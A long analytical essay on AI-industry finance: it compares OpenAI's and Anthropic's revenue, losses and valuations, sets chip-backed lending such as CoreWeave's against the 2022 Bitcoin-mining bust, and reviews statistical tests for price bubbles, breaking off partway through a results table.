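Both adjusted results exclude share-based pay, which came to another $2.6 billion for OpenAI, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). With that included, OpenAI spent about $2.35 for every dollar it took in. Its losses are still growing in dollars but shrinking relative to revenue. Advertising contributes little so far. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI put its advertising revenue at $1 billion a year.

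Anthropic's revenue grew from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). Growth has begun to slow. Revenue rose by $6.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and by $5.4 billion in the third, the first quarter to add less revenue than the one before (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic, First Read*).

Before adjustments, Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. It blames the loss mainly on computing power rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under multi-year contracts. This short-term computing power cost $5 billion, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Matching employees' donations added a non-cash expense of $2 billion.

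OpenAI's most recent figures are weaker. Its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier, and its quarterly performance was running nearly 20% below internal projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Quarterly revenue can still show fast growth for some time after sales have stopped growing. At a steady $50 billion a year, OpenAI would take in $12.5 billion between October and December, 25% more than in the third quarter, because sales in July and August were well below September's.

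### How accounting changes the picture

In September 2026, several news outlets reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue had reached $70 billion. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explains that a lower figure, $50 billion, covers the same business but counts sales through partners differently.

Suppose a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use an AI model, and the cloud company keeps $30. Anthropic records $100 of revenue and $30 of expenses, which is called gross reporting. For certain partner sales, OpenAI records only the $70 it receives, which is called net reporting. The profit is the same either way. Accounting rules allow both methods, depending on which company controls the customer relationship and has to deliver the product. Someone at OpenAI produced the $70 billion figure because investors wanted a number comparable with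 Anthropic's.

If that figure was right, partners were keeping $20 billion of $70 billion, or 29% of what customers paid. Many ChatGPT subscribers pay OpenAI directly, so the partners must have kept a much larger share of the sales they handled.

Anthropic reports gross revenue, but it would still lead OpenAI if it subtracted the share that cloud companies keep. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that nearly half of the company's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If those companies kept 25% of these sales, Anthropic's net revenue in the third quarter would have been about $14.9 billion. If they kept 50%, it would have been about $12.8 billion, still more than OpenAI's $10 billion. Comparisons of the two companies' price-to-sales ratios should still use the same accounting method for both. Adding a cloud company's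 AI sales to Anthropic's could count the same dollar twice.

Anthropic also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but $72.4 billion of that was a non-cash accounting loss. Anthropic had borrowed money through notes that lenders could exchange for shares. When the company's value rose, so did the value of what it owed those lenders, and accounting rules required it to record the increase as a loss.

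*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls the company profitable and notes that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. Its operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash in those six months, but it also paid staff $2.2 billion in shares. Paying in shares uses no cash but leaves existing shareholders with a smaller part of the company. Counting those shares as an expense, Anthropic had a small operating loss. It seems to be roughly breaking even, while OpenAI clearly is not.

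### What the cloud companies spend and earn

In early 2026, Amazon planned about $200 billion of capital expenditure for the year, Alphabet $175–185 billion, and Meta $115–135 billion. Microsoft was spending at a rate of about $150 billion a year. The total is roughly $650 billion, most of it for AI.

Their AI revenue is much harder to measure because they don't report it consistently. Growth in their total cloud revenue gives a rough upper limit on growth in their AI revenue. In the last quarter of 2025, the cloud businesses of Amazon, Microsoft and Google took in about $105 billion, $23 billion more than a year earlier. Annualized, that is an increase of about $92 billion, some of which was unrelated to AI. Wang and Chen conclude that in some parts of the industry, capital expenditure has grown faster than the revenue it was supposed to bring.

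The machines last for several years, so a year's spending should not be compared directly with a year's revenue. Goldman Sachs estimates spending of $765 billion for 2026. To recover that over five years with a 10% return, the owners would need about $202 billion a year after paying for power and staff. Over ten years they would need about $125 billion a year, so the amount depends heavily on how quickly the chips age. The combined third-quarter revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic is equivalent to $108 billion a year. Only part of that reaches the companies that own the data centres, and each further year of building adds more spending to recover.

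The owners can also earn the money back without selling AI directly. Meta and Google use it to choose advertisements and improve their products, which raises their revenue. Still, current AI sales are too low to justify the current level of building, and the companies are betting on several more years of fast growth.

### Crypto companies had revenue too

Some crypto companies have earned real revenue, though critics sometimes write as if none had. Exchanges charge a fee on every trade, and total fees can be very large in a boom. In 2021, Coinbase, the largest American exchange, had one of the most profitable years of any young financial company.

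| | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | $7.84 billion | $3.19 billion |
| Trading fees | $6.84 billion | $2.36 billion |
| Value of customers' trades | $1.67 trillion | $0.83 trillion |
| Net profit or loss | $3.62 billion profit | $2.62 billion loss |

Trading fees fell by about two thirds in 2022, and bitcoin's price fell by 64%. The match is partly a coincidence, but fees can be expected to fall with prices because exchanges charge a percentage of the value traded. An exchange that charges 0.5% earns $300 million when customers trade a million bitcoin at $60,000 each. If the price halves, the same trades bring in $150 million. If customers also trade a third less because they have lost interest, the exchange earns $100 million. At Coinbase, retail investors, who pay the highest fees, cut back the most.

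Some blockchains also earned a lot. Users of Ethereum, the network behind ether, paid almost $10 billion in fees in 2021. They were paying for a working product, but most used it to trade tokens and digital collectibles, so these fees also collapsed when speculation faded.

Stablecoins are the best counterexample. Tether issues a token that it promises to redeem for one dollar, and earns interest on the reserves behind it. Traders use the token heavily, but so do people in countries with weak currencies who want to save or send dollars. Bitcoin lost more than half its value between May and December 2022, while the amount of Tether in circulation fell by only about a fifth, then more than doubled by 2025. The company reported a profit of over $13 billion for 2024. So a small part of crypto seems to have sold something people wanted even when prices were falling.

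### Would AI revenue survive a slump?

People subscribe to ChatGPT to use it, not to resell the subscription. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) classified a large sample of messages from consumer accounts and found that nearly four fifths of conversations involved practical advice, looking for information, or writing. Several of the researchers worked at OpenAI, but the result is hard to dismiss because it is roughly what one would see by watching people use ChatGPT.

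The fall in AI shares in October and November 2026 was a first test of whether AI revenue depends on speculation. Nvidia's share price almost halved, while OpenAI's annualized revenue stayed flat. If OpenAI's income depended on AI share prices as Coinbase's did on bitcoin, it would probably have dropped sharply. This is good evidence that most of OpenAI's revenue isn't speculative, though two months is a short time and revenue did stop growing.

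A longer slump could reduce AI revenue indirectly, because some AI customers depend on investors' money. Yahoo ran one of the most useful sites on the early web, but many of its advertisers were internet start-ups spending venture capital. When that funding stopped in the dot-com crash, Yahoo's revenue fell 35%, from $1.11 billion in 2000 to $717 million in 2001. Anthropic gets about a quarter of its revenue from its five largest customers. In 2025 its largest customers reportedly included Cursor, a coding start-up that was raising venture money. There is no public estimate of how much of either laboratory's revenue comes from such companies, although that would be one of the most useful numbers for forecasters.

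Customers could also leave quickly. Most of Anthropic's business customers pay for what they use, and many can cut back or cancel with little or no notice, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). In June 2026, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted sales still to deliver, roughly two months of revenue at the third-quarter rate, while its own purchase commitments and leases run to hundreds of billions of dollars. The company has been offering discounts to customers who commit to a minimum spend over several years. It also estimates that 5–7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found were breaking its usage rules, and it will presumably lose much of that revenue.

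If Anthropic's revenue dropped by 35%, as Yahoo's did, and its costs stayed at $17.5 billion a quarter, it would lose about $6.5 billion a quarter. It had $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, before its share offering, so it could cover those losses for a long time. The danger would come later, as its commitments fall due. OpenAI is less able to absorb such a drop, since it already loses more than $6.5 billion a quarter.

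### Price cuts and open-weight models

Competition may threaten AI revenue more than a fall in share prices would. Discounts and lower prices on new models reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Without them, its revenue would have grown by about 52% rather than 47%. OpenAI also cut prices on its newest models to win business customers.

Prices for a fixed level of ability have fallen much faster than that. *LLM Inference Prices Have Fallen Rapidly but Unequally Across Tasks* (Cottier et al., 2025) estimated that the cost of matching a given test score fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the test. The laboratories' revenue has grown anyway, because customers keep moving to newer, more expensive models and using them for more work. If the price halves, usage has to double to keep revenue level, and so far it has much more than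 doubled.

Open-weight models make this harder to sustain, because their developers publish the trained model and any cloud company can run it and charge little more than the cost of the computing. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that did about as well as OpenAI's o1 on many reasoning tests, and charged less than a twentieth as much for its output. Nvidia's shares fell 17% in a day. But the expected collapse in the laboratories' revenue did not happen, and Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 86 times its revenue in the last quarter of 2024. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated in mid-2025 that open-weight models handled only 13% of businesses' AI work, down from 19% six months before.

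That estimate is old and comes from an interested party. A laboratory can charge high prices only while customers think its best model is worth paying extra for. If the free alternatives become good enough for most office work, usage could keep growing while profit margins shrink. The airline industry, for example, has billions of customers but has earned its shareholders very little.

### Working backwards from the price

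We can ask what AI companies would have to earn to justify a given price, even though we can't say what they will earn. Suppose investors value a company at $1 trillion and want a return of 10% a year. If the company pays no dividends and issues no new shares, the whole return has to come from an increase in its value.

1. After ten years the company must be worth $1 trillion × 1.10¹⁰ = $2.59 trillion.
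2. If investors then pay 25 times yearly earnings, it must earn $2.59 trillion / 25 = $104 billion a year.
3. If it keeps 25% of revenue as profit, it must take in $104 billion / 0.25 = $415 billion a year.

In general, for a value today $V$, required return $r$, a period of $T$ years, a multiple of earnings $k$ and a profit margin $m$, the required revenue is

$$R = \frac{V(1+r)^T}{k \, m}$$

The next table varies the margin and the required return and keeps the other assumptions.

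| Profit margin | 8% return | 10% return | 15% return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | $576 billion | $692 billion | $1,079 billion |
| 25% | $345 billion | $415 billion | $647 billion |
| 35% | $247 billion | $296 billion | $462 billion |

A 10% return is about what US shares have earned over the long run, and investors in a risky young company would normally want more. The profit margin matters at least as much as the required return, which is why price competition is so important. Alphabet kept about a third of its revenue as profit in 2025, while large retailers keep a few percent. The $415 billion revenue estimate also makes the generous assumption that the company issues no new shares. If stock awards to staff increased the number of shares by 3% a year, the company would need about $558 billion of revenue for each existing share to earn 10%.

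Anthropic's opening price on its first day of trading valued it at slightly more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). At the closing price on 30 November, it was worth about $1.9 trillion. Under the middle assumptions, it would need annual revenue of about $790 billion by 2036, or a little over $600 billion in today's money if inflation averages 2.5%. Only Amazon and Walmart took in more than the inflation-adjusted figure in 2025.

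Anthropic's third-quarter revenue amounts to $68 billion a year, so it would have to grow about 28% a year for ten years, far below its recent growth rate. If revenue doubled in the first year, the required rate for the other nine would fall to about 22%. If revenue did not grow for a year, the required rate would rise to about 31%. At a valuation of $1 trillion, OpenAI would need to grow its revenue about 24% a year from $50 billion now and turn a very large loss into a 25% margin.

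Amazon has managed this kind of growth. Its revenue rose from $34 billion in 2010 to $386 billion in 2020, or 27% a year, though it kept only about 6% of its 2020 revenue as profit. So Anthropic's share price isn't absurd, but to justify it, the company would have to match one of the fastest expansions in business history, starting from twice the revenue and ending with a profit margin several times Amazon's.

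The same calculation for bitcoin has only one step. Someone who paid $42,900 for a bitcoin on 5 December 2026 and wants a 10% annual return needs to sell it for about $111,000 ten years later. Bitcoin has no earnings, margins or customers to use in judging whether that price is plausible.

### Does revenue prove that the price is fair?

Optimists about AI argue that the industry, unlike a typical bubble, already has substantial revenue. Customers pay tens of billions of dollars a year, revenue has grown faster than almost anyone predicted, and at least one leading laboratory roughly breaks even. Investors also respond to bad news about sales as if they care about future cash. On 4 December 2026 CoreWeave and other AI shares fell after a report that OpenAI was behind its revenue targets, and shares in Oracle, which is building data centres for OpenAI, reached their lowest price in more than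 three years, according to The Straits Times.

Sceptics reply that useful technology can still be overpriced. In *Valuing AI* (2026), the veteran investor Jeremy Grantham argues that great innovations reliably produce great bubbles because everybody can see that they matter. He adds that markets tend to put the highest prices on earnings when earnings are already at a peak. In March 2000, US shares cost 35 times their record earnings. Grantham defines a bubble as a price two standard deviations above its long-term trend. This test is weak because a lasting rise in profits could also trigger it, and he concedes that US shares never fell all the way back to trend after their 2021 peak.

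Individual companies support the sceptics' case better. Cisco, which sold the equipment that ran the internet, was worth about $555 billion in March 2000 and had revenue of $18.9 billion that year. The formula above, with the same assumptions, gives a required revenue of $230 billion by 2010, or growth of 28% a year, the same rate Anthropic needs now. Cisco's revenue did grow, but only to $40 billion. Its shares lost almost 90% of their value by 2002 and did not return to their old peak until December 2025. Amazon's shares fell by more than 90% between late 1999 and late 2001, even though it had steady customers and its revenue nearly doubled over those two years. Investors who held on eventually made large gains.

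When Coinbase listed in April 2021, it was worth about $86 billion, or 24 times its profit for that year. On the assumptions above, it needed to grow only about 16% a year from its 2021 revenue, so it looked much safer than Anthropic does today. By the end of 2022 its shares had fallen 89%. The calculation failed because it started from boom-time revenue. Cisco had a milder version of the same problem, since some of its customers were telecoms companies that went bankrupt.

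Revenue lets investors check a price like Anthropic's against new figures every three months, though the sceptics are right that it doesn't settle the question. Growth of 28% a year for a decade is possible, but very few companies of this size have done it. Investors who expect it should also expect the price to fall sharply whenever quarterly results are disappointing.

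## Could loans secured on AI chips fail as loans on Bitcoin mining machines did?

Loans secured on AI chips could fail in much the same way, but most are probably safer. In 2022 bitcoin miners' income collapsed along with the resale value of the machines they had borrowed against, so lenders could recover little from either. AI chips also lose value quickly, and some of the companies that buy them are deep in debt. But many AI chips are covered by long contracts with customers such as Meta, which can easily afford to pay, and the largest buyers cover most of their spending from profits. Companies like CoreWeave have the riskiest debt, especially the part that isn't secured on chips or contracts.

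### What a mining machine earns

Bitcoin's software pays out a fixed number of new coins a day, however many machines compete for them. In 2021 and 2022 it paid about 900. A machine's expected daily income, leaving out small transaction fees, is

$$\text{income} = \frac{h}{H} \times 900 \times P$$

where $h$ is the machine's computing power, $H$ is the computing power of all the machines in the world, and $P$ is the price of bitcoin. Every new machine raises $H$ and so takes income from the others.

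The table applies this to a typical machine of the time, which made 100 trillion guesses a second and used about 3 kilowatts. The prices and totals are rounded.

| | November 2021 | December 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Price of bitcoin | $65,000 | $16,500 |
| All machines, in trillions of guesses a second | 160 million | 250 million |
| Income per day | $36.56 | $5.94 |
| Electricity at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour | $5.12 | $5.12 |
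| Left for debt and everything else | $31.44 | $0.82 |

Bitcoin's price fell by 75%, but the owner's daily income after paying for electricity fell by 97%. If nobody had added machines, the owner would still have made about $4.16 a day, but the new machines took away most of that.

Miners kept adding machines during the slump because they had ordered them during the boom. Such a machine cost about $10,000 in late 2021 and, at the income miners earned that November, would have paid for itself in less than a year. Manufacturers took deposits and delivered months later. In December 2021, the mining company Marathon ordered 78,000 machines for about $879 million, to be delivered between July and December 2022. By the time deliveries were due, bitcoin was trading at around $20,000 or less.

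### The mining bust of 2022

Bloomberg News reported in June 2022 that miners had up to $4 billion of loans secured on their machines, and that a growing number of them owed more than the machines were worth. According to the data site Hashrate Index, the price of efficient machines fell 87%, from about $119 per trillion guesses a second in May 2021 to about $16 in December 2022. Buyers would not pay much for a machine that earned 82 cents a day, so the collateral lost value as the miners' income fell.

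Lenders took back tens of thousands of machines. In August 2022 the miner Stronghold agreed to hand over about 26,200 of them to NYDIG, a bitcoin finance company, to cancel $67 million of debt. That works out at about $2,600 a machine. The following February Core Scientific gave NYDIG about 27,400 machines to cancel $38.6 million, or about $1,400 each. (The machines weren't identical, so the two figures are only roughly comparable.)

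Iris Energy, now called IREN, borrowed through subsidiaries whose debts the parent company did not guarantee. By November 2022, two subsidiaries' mining machines earned about $2 million a month after electricity, while their monthly loan payments were $7 million. Iris let those subsidiaries default on about $103 million and kept the rest of its business. NYDIG, the lender, pursued the parent for years and got $20 million in a settlement in 2025.

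Core Scientific owed more than $1 billion when it went bankrupt in December 2022. Its mining still brought in more cash than it cost to run, but not enough to pay for the machines. It had also hosted machines for the crypto lender Celsius under a contract that should have protected it. But Celsius went bankrupt in the same slump, in July 2022, and stopped covering the rising cost of power.

The company kept operating in bankruptcy, and by the time it emerged in January 2024, bitcoin had recovered to about $40,000. Creditors received a mix of new debt and shares, and the old shareholders kept roughly 60% of the company. By July, after the hosting deal with CoreWeave, the share price had about tripled. Creditors who took shares did far better than a lender who seized machines and sold them when prices were lowest, although they could hardly have expected an AI boom to raise the value of their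 shares.

### Nvidia's crypto slumps

Miners of ether used graphics cards, so Nvidia has already been through two crypto busts as a supplier. Ether lost more than 90% of its value during 2018. Miners stopped buying cards and sold their old ones, which left shops with a large stock of unsold new cards. Nvidia shipped almost none of its mid-priced gaming chips for a quarter while shops sold that stock. Its gaming revenue fell 46% between the quarters ending in October 2018 and January 2019, and its shares lost more than half their value in under three months. Weak demand in China and slow early sales of its latest cards also contributed.

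The second slump came in 2022. Nvidia's gaming revenue fell 44% in one quarter, to $2.04 billion, and the company took charges of about $1.3 billion, mainly for excess stock. That September, Ethereum changed its software so that it no longer needed miners, and most of the demand for mining cards disappeared immediately.

Investors struggled to foresee either slump because they didn't know how many gaming cards went to miners. In May 2022 Nvidia paid $5.5 million to settle SEC charges that it had failed to disclose how much mining had contributed to its gaming sales in two quarters of its 2018 financial year. The company neither admitted nor denied the findings. The penalty equalled about two hours of Nvidia's revenue at the time, so it can't have been much of a deterrent.

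The same could happen with AI chips if many borrowers failed at the same time. Lenders would sell or rent out the seized chips in competition with Nvidia's new ones, just when customers were cutting orders.

### How AI companies borrow

CoreWeave, the clearest case, had $46.9 billion of debt at the end of September 2026, according to *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (Dina, 2026). (Other totals range from about $43 billion to $51 billion, depending on the date and what they include.) In the third quarter, its revenue rose 168% to $3.66 billion and its operating income was $207 million, but it paid $846 million in interest. Operating income is calculated after subtracting depreciation, which uses no cash, so CoreWeave had more cash available than that figure suggests. Still, it plans to spend $37 billion to $39 billion on equipment and buildings this year,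 nearly three times its annual revenue.

Much of CoreWeave's borrowing works like Iris Energy's. CoreWeave signs a contract with a customer and sets up a subsidiary to hold the contract and the chips, and the subsidiary borrows against both. The customer's payments go into the subsidiary's account and repay its lenders first. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals*, compared seven of these loans and found that they finance 60% to 90% of the equipment's cost, so CoreWeave has to fund the rest.

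But these loans account for only a small part of CoreWeave's recent borrowing. Its debt grew by $25.9 billion in the first nine months of 2026, of which $8.0 billion was in the subsidiaries and $17.9 billion was debt of the parent company or credit from suppliers. In the third quarter, the principal due in 2027 rose from $6.2 billion to $11.0 billion.

Investors treat CoreWeave's ordinary bonds very differently from its debt secured on chips and a contract with Meta. 金融界's *认购订单超100亿美元！CoreWeave(CRWV.US)完成43.5亿美元贷款，凭Meta合同与AI芯片担保获投资级定价* (2026) reports that in early December a CoreWeave subsidiary borrowed $4.35 billion against such security for six years, at three percentage points above the benchmark rate. Investors offered more than twice the amount it sought. The money will buy chips for a data centre in Georgia that CoreWeave runs with Core Scientific. Yet on 3 December CoreWeave's own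 bonds due in 2032 traded at about 79 cents on the dollar, after falling below 72 cents the week before. Dina writes that the expected yield on the Meta-backed loan was about half that on the company's ordinary bonds.

The price of default insurance also shows how nervous investors are. The buyer of a credit default swap pays a yearly fee, and the seller covers the loss if the borrower defaults. *What CoreWeave's CDS spike means for AI debt* (Owen, 2026) reports that the fee for five years of cover on CoreWeave rose above 11.4% of the insured amount in October 2026. It cites an analyst at S&P Global who said that 10% or more is generally a sign of distress. The fee reached a record 13.14% on 25 November, according to *CoreWeave (NASDAQ* (Prior, 2026).

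A common assumption is that bondholders would recover 40 cents on the dollar after a default. The seller would then lose $60 on every $100 of cover. It collects $13.14 a year, so it breaks even if the chance of default is about one in five each year. Over five years, the chance is about two in three, close to the 68% in Prior's headline. The real chance is probably lower, because sellers also charge for taking the risk. The fee then fell by more than two percentage points in the week of the Meta-backed loan, though it was still over twice its June level.

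*The cost of insuring against AI company defaults spikes* (DiMauro, 2026) reports that investors have been buying similar insurance on Oracle's debt. Oracle already owed about $108 billion in late 2025 and is building data centres largely for OpenAI. Unlike CoreWeave, it has a large, profitable software business that would survive if OpenAI rented less.

Stronger companies also borrow through separate entities. In October 2025 Meta and the investment firm Blue Owl set up a joint venture that borrowed about $27 billion to build a data centre in Louisiana. Meta rents the site for four years at a time. If Meta leaves early and the site is then worth less than an agreed amount, Meta has to compensate the investors. The debt depends on buildings and power connections, which last much longer than chips.

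A large part of the money comes from private credit funds, which lend directly to companies on behalf of insurers, pension funds and wealthy individuals. Blackstone and Magnetar led CoreWeave's first big chip loan in 2023. Slashdot's *CoreWeave's Debt Stress Tests Private Credit's AI Financing Boom* (2026) quotes a Reuters report that called the fall in CoreWeave's bonds in mid-October one of the clearest market tests of such lending to AI.

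### When would a chip loan go bad?

Suppose a company buys a $100 million cluster with $30 million of its own money and a $70 million loan. If it repays $14 million at the end of each year for five years, it still owes $42 million after two years.

If the company defaults at that point, the lender loses money only if the cluster sells for less than $42 million, or 42% of its original price. The company bears the first losses, so at a resale value of $50 million the lender is repaid in full and the company keeps $8 million. If the chips had lost 87% of their value, as mining machines did, the cluster would sell for $13 million and the lender would lose $29 million.

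To find the rent at which the company gets into trouble, we need a few more assumptions:

- The cluster has 2,500 chips, at $40,000 each including servers and networking.
- Customers rent them 85% of the time, which gives 18.6 million chip-hours a year.
- Power, space and staff cost $12 million a year.
- The loan charges 10% interest.

In the third year the company has to pay $14 million of principal, $4.2 million of interest and $12 million of running costs, or $30.2 million in all. To cover this, it needs a rent of about $1.62 per chip-hour. If the rent is lower, it has to find cash elsewhere or default.

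The lender could also take over the cluster and rent it out. The rent it would need to recover its $42 million with interest depends on how much longer customers will want the chips:

| Years of use left | Rent the lender needs |
|---|---|
| 2 | $1.94 |
| 3 | $1.55 |
| 4 | $1.36 |

A buyer would make much the same calculation before offering $42 million, so a fall in rents also lowers the resale value, which is the problem mining lenders had.

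The size of the loan also matters a lot. If the company had borrowed $90 million, it would still owe $54 million after two years and would need a rent of $1.90. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) reports in *CoreWeave* that CoreWeave told investors its new Meta-backed loan would finance more than 90% of the cost. Lenders evidently trust Meta's contract more than the chips' resale value.

### How long do chips keep their value?

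The best evidence on this comes from the H100, an Nvidia chip that went on sale in 2022 and would fit the example's price fairly well. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reports that it rented for $3.28 an hour on 7 September 2026, 22% more than a month earlier. Companies that couldn't get enough of Nvidia's newer chips were apparently renting old ones instead. The B200, which is two years newer, rented for $6.75. Any single figure is approximate. In mid-October the H100's price was $2.74 in one index of actual transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (EconoTimes, 2026).

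At $2.74 an hour, the cluster in the example would bring in $51 million a year, and rents could fall by about 41% before the company had trouble paying its loan. H100 rents have fallen further than that before, though the margin would be comfortable for many other assets. On some marketplaces, they fell from around $8 an hour in 2023 to around $2 in late 2024, as supply caught up with demand. That 75% fall took place during a boom and was almost as large as what happened to mining machines.

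Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* argues that open-weight models will keep older chips useful, because customers can run these models cheaply on rented hardware. That is plausible, but Ornn runs a marketplace for computing power. Prices during a shortage are also weak evidence of what old chips will earn when new ones are easy to get.

The investor Michael Burry has argued since 2025 that big technology companies exaggerate their profits by assuming that chips last longer than they do. Most of them, like CoreWeave, spread the cost of servers over five or six years. In the example, a six-year life means depreciation of $16.7 million a year, and a three-year life means $33.3 million. With rents at $2.74, the company's third-year profit before tax would be about $18 million if it assumed a six-year life and less than $2 million if it assumed three years.

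A wrong assumption in the accounts about how long chips stay useful doesn't change a company's cash, so it doesn't by itself make the company miss a loan payment. But it can mislead shareholders, and it may encourage the company to borrow for longer than its chips will earn good money. So far, high rents for a four-year-old chip are evidence against Burry's shortest estimates of two or three years.

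### Why AI loans are mostly safer

The formula set miners' earnings each day, whereas AI cloud companies often agree prices for years ahead. CoreWeave had $132.5 billion of contracted future revenue at the end of September, according to Dina. Its first big chip loan, a 2023 facility of up to $2.3 billion, survived the collapse in H100 rental prices. Cape Fear Advisors report that it was down to $1.1 billion by the end of September 2026.

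The contracts don't always last as long as the loans. A $2.6 billion loan that CoreWeave took out in August 2026 runs for about five years, but the contracts behind it average about three (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five*). CoreWeave's public filings leave out the repayment schedule, so outsiders can't tell how much it will still owe when the contracts end. In the example above, the balance at that point would be $28 million, and the lender would then depend on market rents for three-year-old chips.

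If an AI laboratory stops paying, another company can rent its chips, whereas a new owner of a Bitcoin mining machine would have its earnings set by the same formula as the old owner. AI chips also don't have to share a fixed daily payout, as mining machines do. These advantages would shrink in a general slump, when many chip owners would be looking for new customers at once.

The other large difference is that most AI spending doesn't depend on loans secured on chips. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta pay for data centres out of operating cash, according to *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). This slightly overstates their reliance on cash, since Meta sold $30 billion of bonds in October 2025 and others have borrowed too. They would still owe that money if every AI chip became worthless, but they could probably repay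 it from their advertising, software and shopping businesses.

### Who loses if a customer or a cloud company fails?

If one of CoreWeave's customers goes bankrupt, the subsidiary that holds the customer's contract loses its income but still owes its lenders. CoreWeave guarantees most of these loans, so it has to make up the shortfall, and the lenders can seize the chips if it doesn't. CoreWeave's shareholders lose first. Its ordinary bondholders are next, because they have no claim on particular chips and the subsidiaries' lenders are paid first from the customers' cash. This helps explain why those bonds trade so far below face value while investors compete to lend against Meta's contract. Ehsan (2026) also warns in *CoreWeave Can Now Borrow at 7% With Meta's Name on the Loan* that shareholders may be paid last.

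The lenders have less protection if CoreWeave itself fails. Cape Fear Advisors note that the customer's duty to pay depends on CoreWeave delivering the computing power. If CoreWeave runs out of money with a data centre half built, Meta may owe nothing, however strong Meta's finances are. The Korea Times reported that in November Microsoft was already tightening its oversight of some projects by smaller cloud companies, including IREN and Nebius. Customers who have paid in advance could also lose money. CoreWeave expected to collect about $9 billion in prepayments and deposits in the three months after its November results.

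Private credit funds and insurers would bear much of any loss on the loans, which would eventually affect the people whose savings they invest. These funds and insurers are less likely to cause a sudden panic than crypto lenders were in 2022. Celsius and BlockFi had lent out deposits that customers expected to be able to withdraw at any time, whereas most private credit funds lock up investors' money for years or limit quarterly withdrawals. Losses on AI chip loans would therefore probably spread more slowly, and investors might not learn about them for some time.

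## Can statistical tests and past booms tell us whether AI shares will crash?

We can't predict from statistical tests or past booms whether AI shares will crash, but past booms do provide a starting estimate. When a US industry's share prices have doubled within two years and beaten the market by 100 percentage points, they have gone on to crash about half the time. Statistical tests can show that a price is accelerating, but they often signal a bubble years too early, and they can't distinguish a bubble from a price rise driven by very fast profit growth.

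### Tests for explosive prices

The most common tests look at how a price depends on its own past. In the simplest version, the tester fits this equation to a series of prices:

$$x_t = \mu + \delta x_{t-1} + u_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the price in week $t$, $\mu$ is a constant, and $u_t$ is that week's surprise. The test is about $\delta$. If $\delta$ is 1, this week's price is last week's price plus a surprise and perhaps a steady drift, which is roughly how share prices behave most of the time. If $\delta$ is below 1, the price tends to return to an average. If it is above 1, gains lead to larger gains, and economists call the price explosive. With a $\delta$ of 1.02 and no constant, a price of $100 would grow to about $280 in a year.

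Bubbles should look explosive because the bubble part of a price must grow at the required rate of return while the bubble lasts. Fundamental value usually grows more slowly, since shareholders receive part of their return in cash. But soaring profits can also make a share price explosive without a bubble. Many researchers therefore test the price relative to dividends or earnings.

A single test on all the data tends to miss bubbles, because after a crash the price seems to have returned to its average. In 2011, Peter Phillips, Yangru Wu and Jun Yu addressed this by testing a short early period, then repeating the test each time they added another month of data. Their method dates the start of a bubble to when the test statistic first rises above a threshold, and the end to when it falls back below. An early boom and bust can still hide a later one, so in 2015 Phillips, Shuping Shi and Yu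 varied the starting month as well. With 100 months of data and a minimum period of 20 months, the 2011 method needs 81 regressions and the 2015 method needs 3,321.

The 2011 method dates the dot-com bubble in the Nasdaq from June 1995 to September 2000. The index was below 1,000 in June 1995 and never fell below 1,100 in the bust, so someone who sold at the first signal would have got less for their shares than someone who sold at the bottom, before counting interest on the cash. The 2015 method also flags the US boom of the mid-1950s, which didn't end in a crash.

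These tests have a similar record in crypto. In *Datestamping the Bitcoin and Ethereum bubbles* (2018), Shaen Corbet, Brian Lucey and Larisa Yarovaya compared prices with measures of network activity and concluded that bitcoin was "almost certainly" in a bubble. Their data ended in early November 2017, when the price was about $7,000. The price nearly tripled within six weeks, then crashed. They were right about the bubble, but a short seller who acted on their result could easily have gone bankrupt before the crash. An earlier study of prices on Mt. Gox, by Adrian Cheung, Eduardo Roca and Jen-Je Su, found three large bubbles between 2011 and 2013, and several very brief ones that a trader would probably count as false alarms.

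### Are AI share prices explosive?

The older thresholds assume that a share's volatility stays about the same. But share prices go through calm and turbulent periods, and a few big rises in a turbulent period can look like acceleration. In *Is There an AI Bubble?*, Abir Sarkar and Martin Wells, statisticians at Cornell University, set their thresholds with simulations in which volatility changes over time, and use a separate threshold for the end of a bubble. They argue that the 2011 method gave a false alarm for Nvidia between June and November 2023, when the share's volatility jumped.

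They ran both tests on 12 large technology and chip companies. For 2022 to early 2026, the older test found bubbles in all of them except Tesla. The new test found bubbles in six.

| Company | Result of the new test, 2022–2026 |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | bubble from November 2023 to September 2024 |
| TSMC, which makes most advanced AI chips | bubble from September 2025, continuing when the data ended |
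| Alphabet | bubble from October 2025, continuing when the data ended |
| Micron, which makes memory chips | bubble from October 2025, continuing when the data ended |
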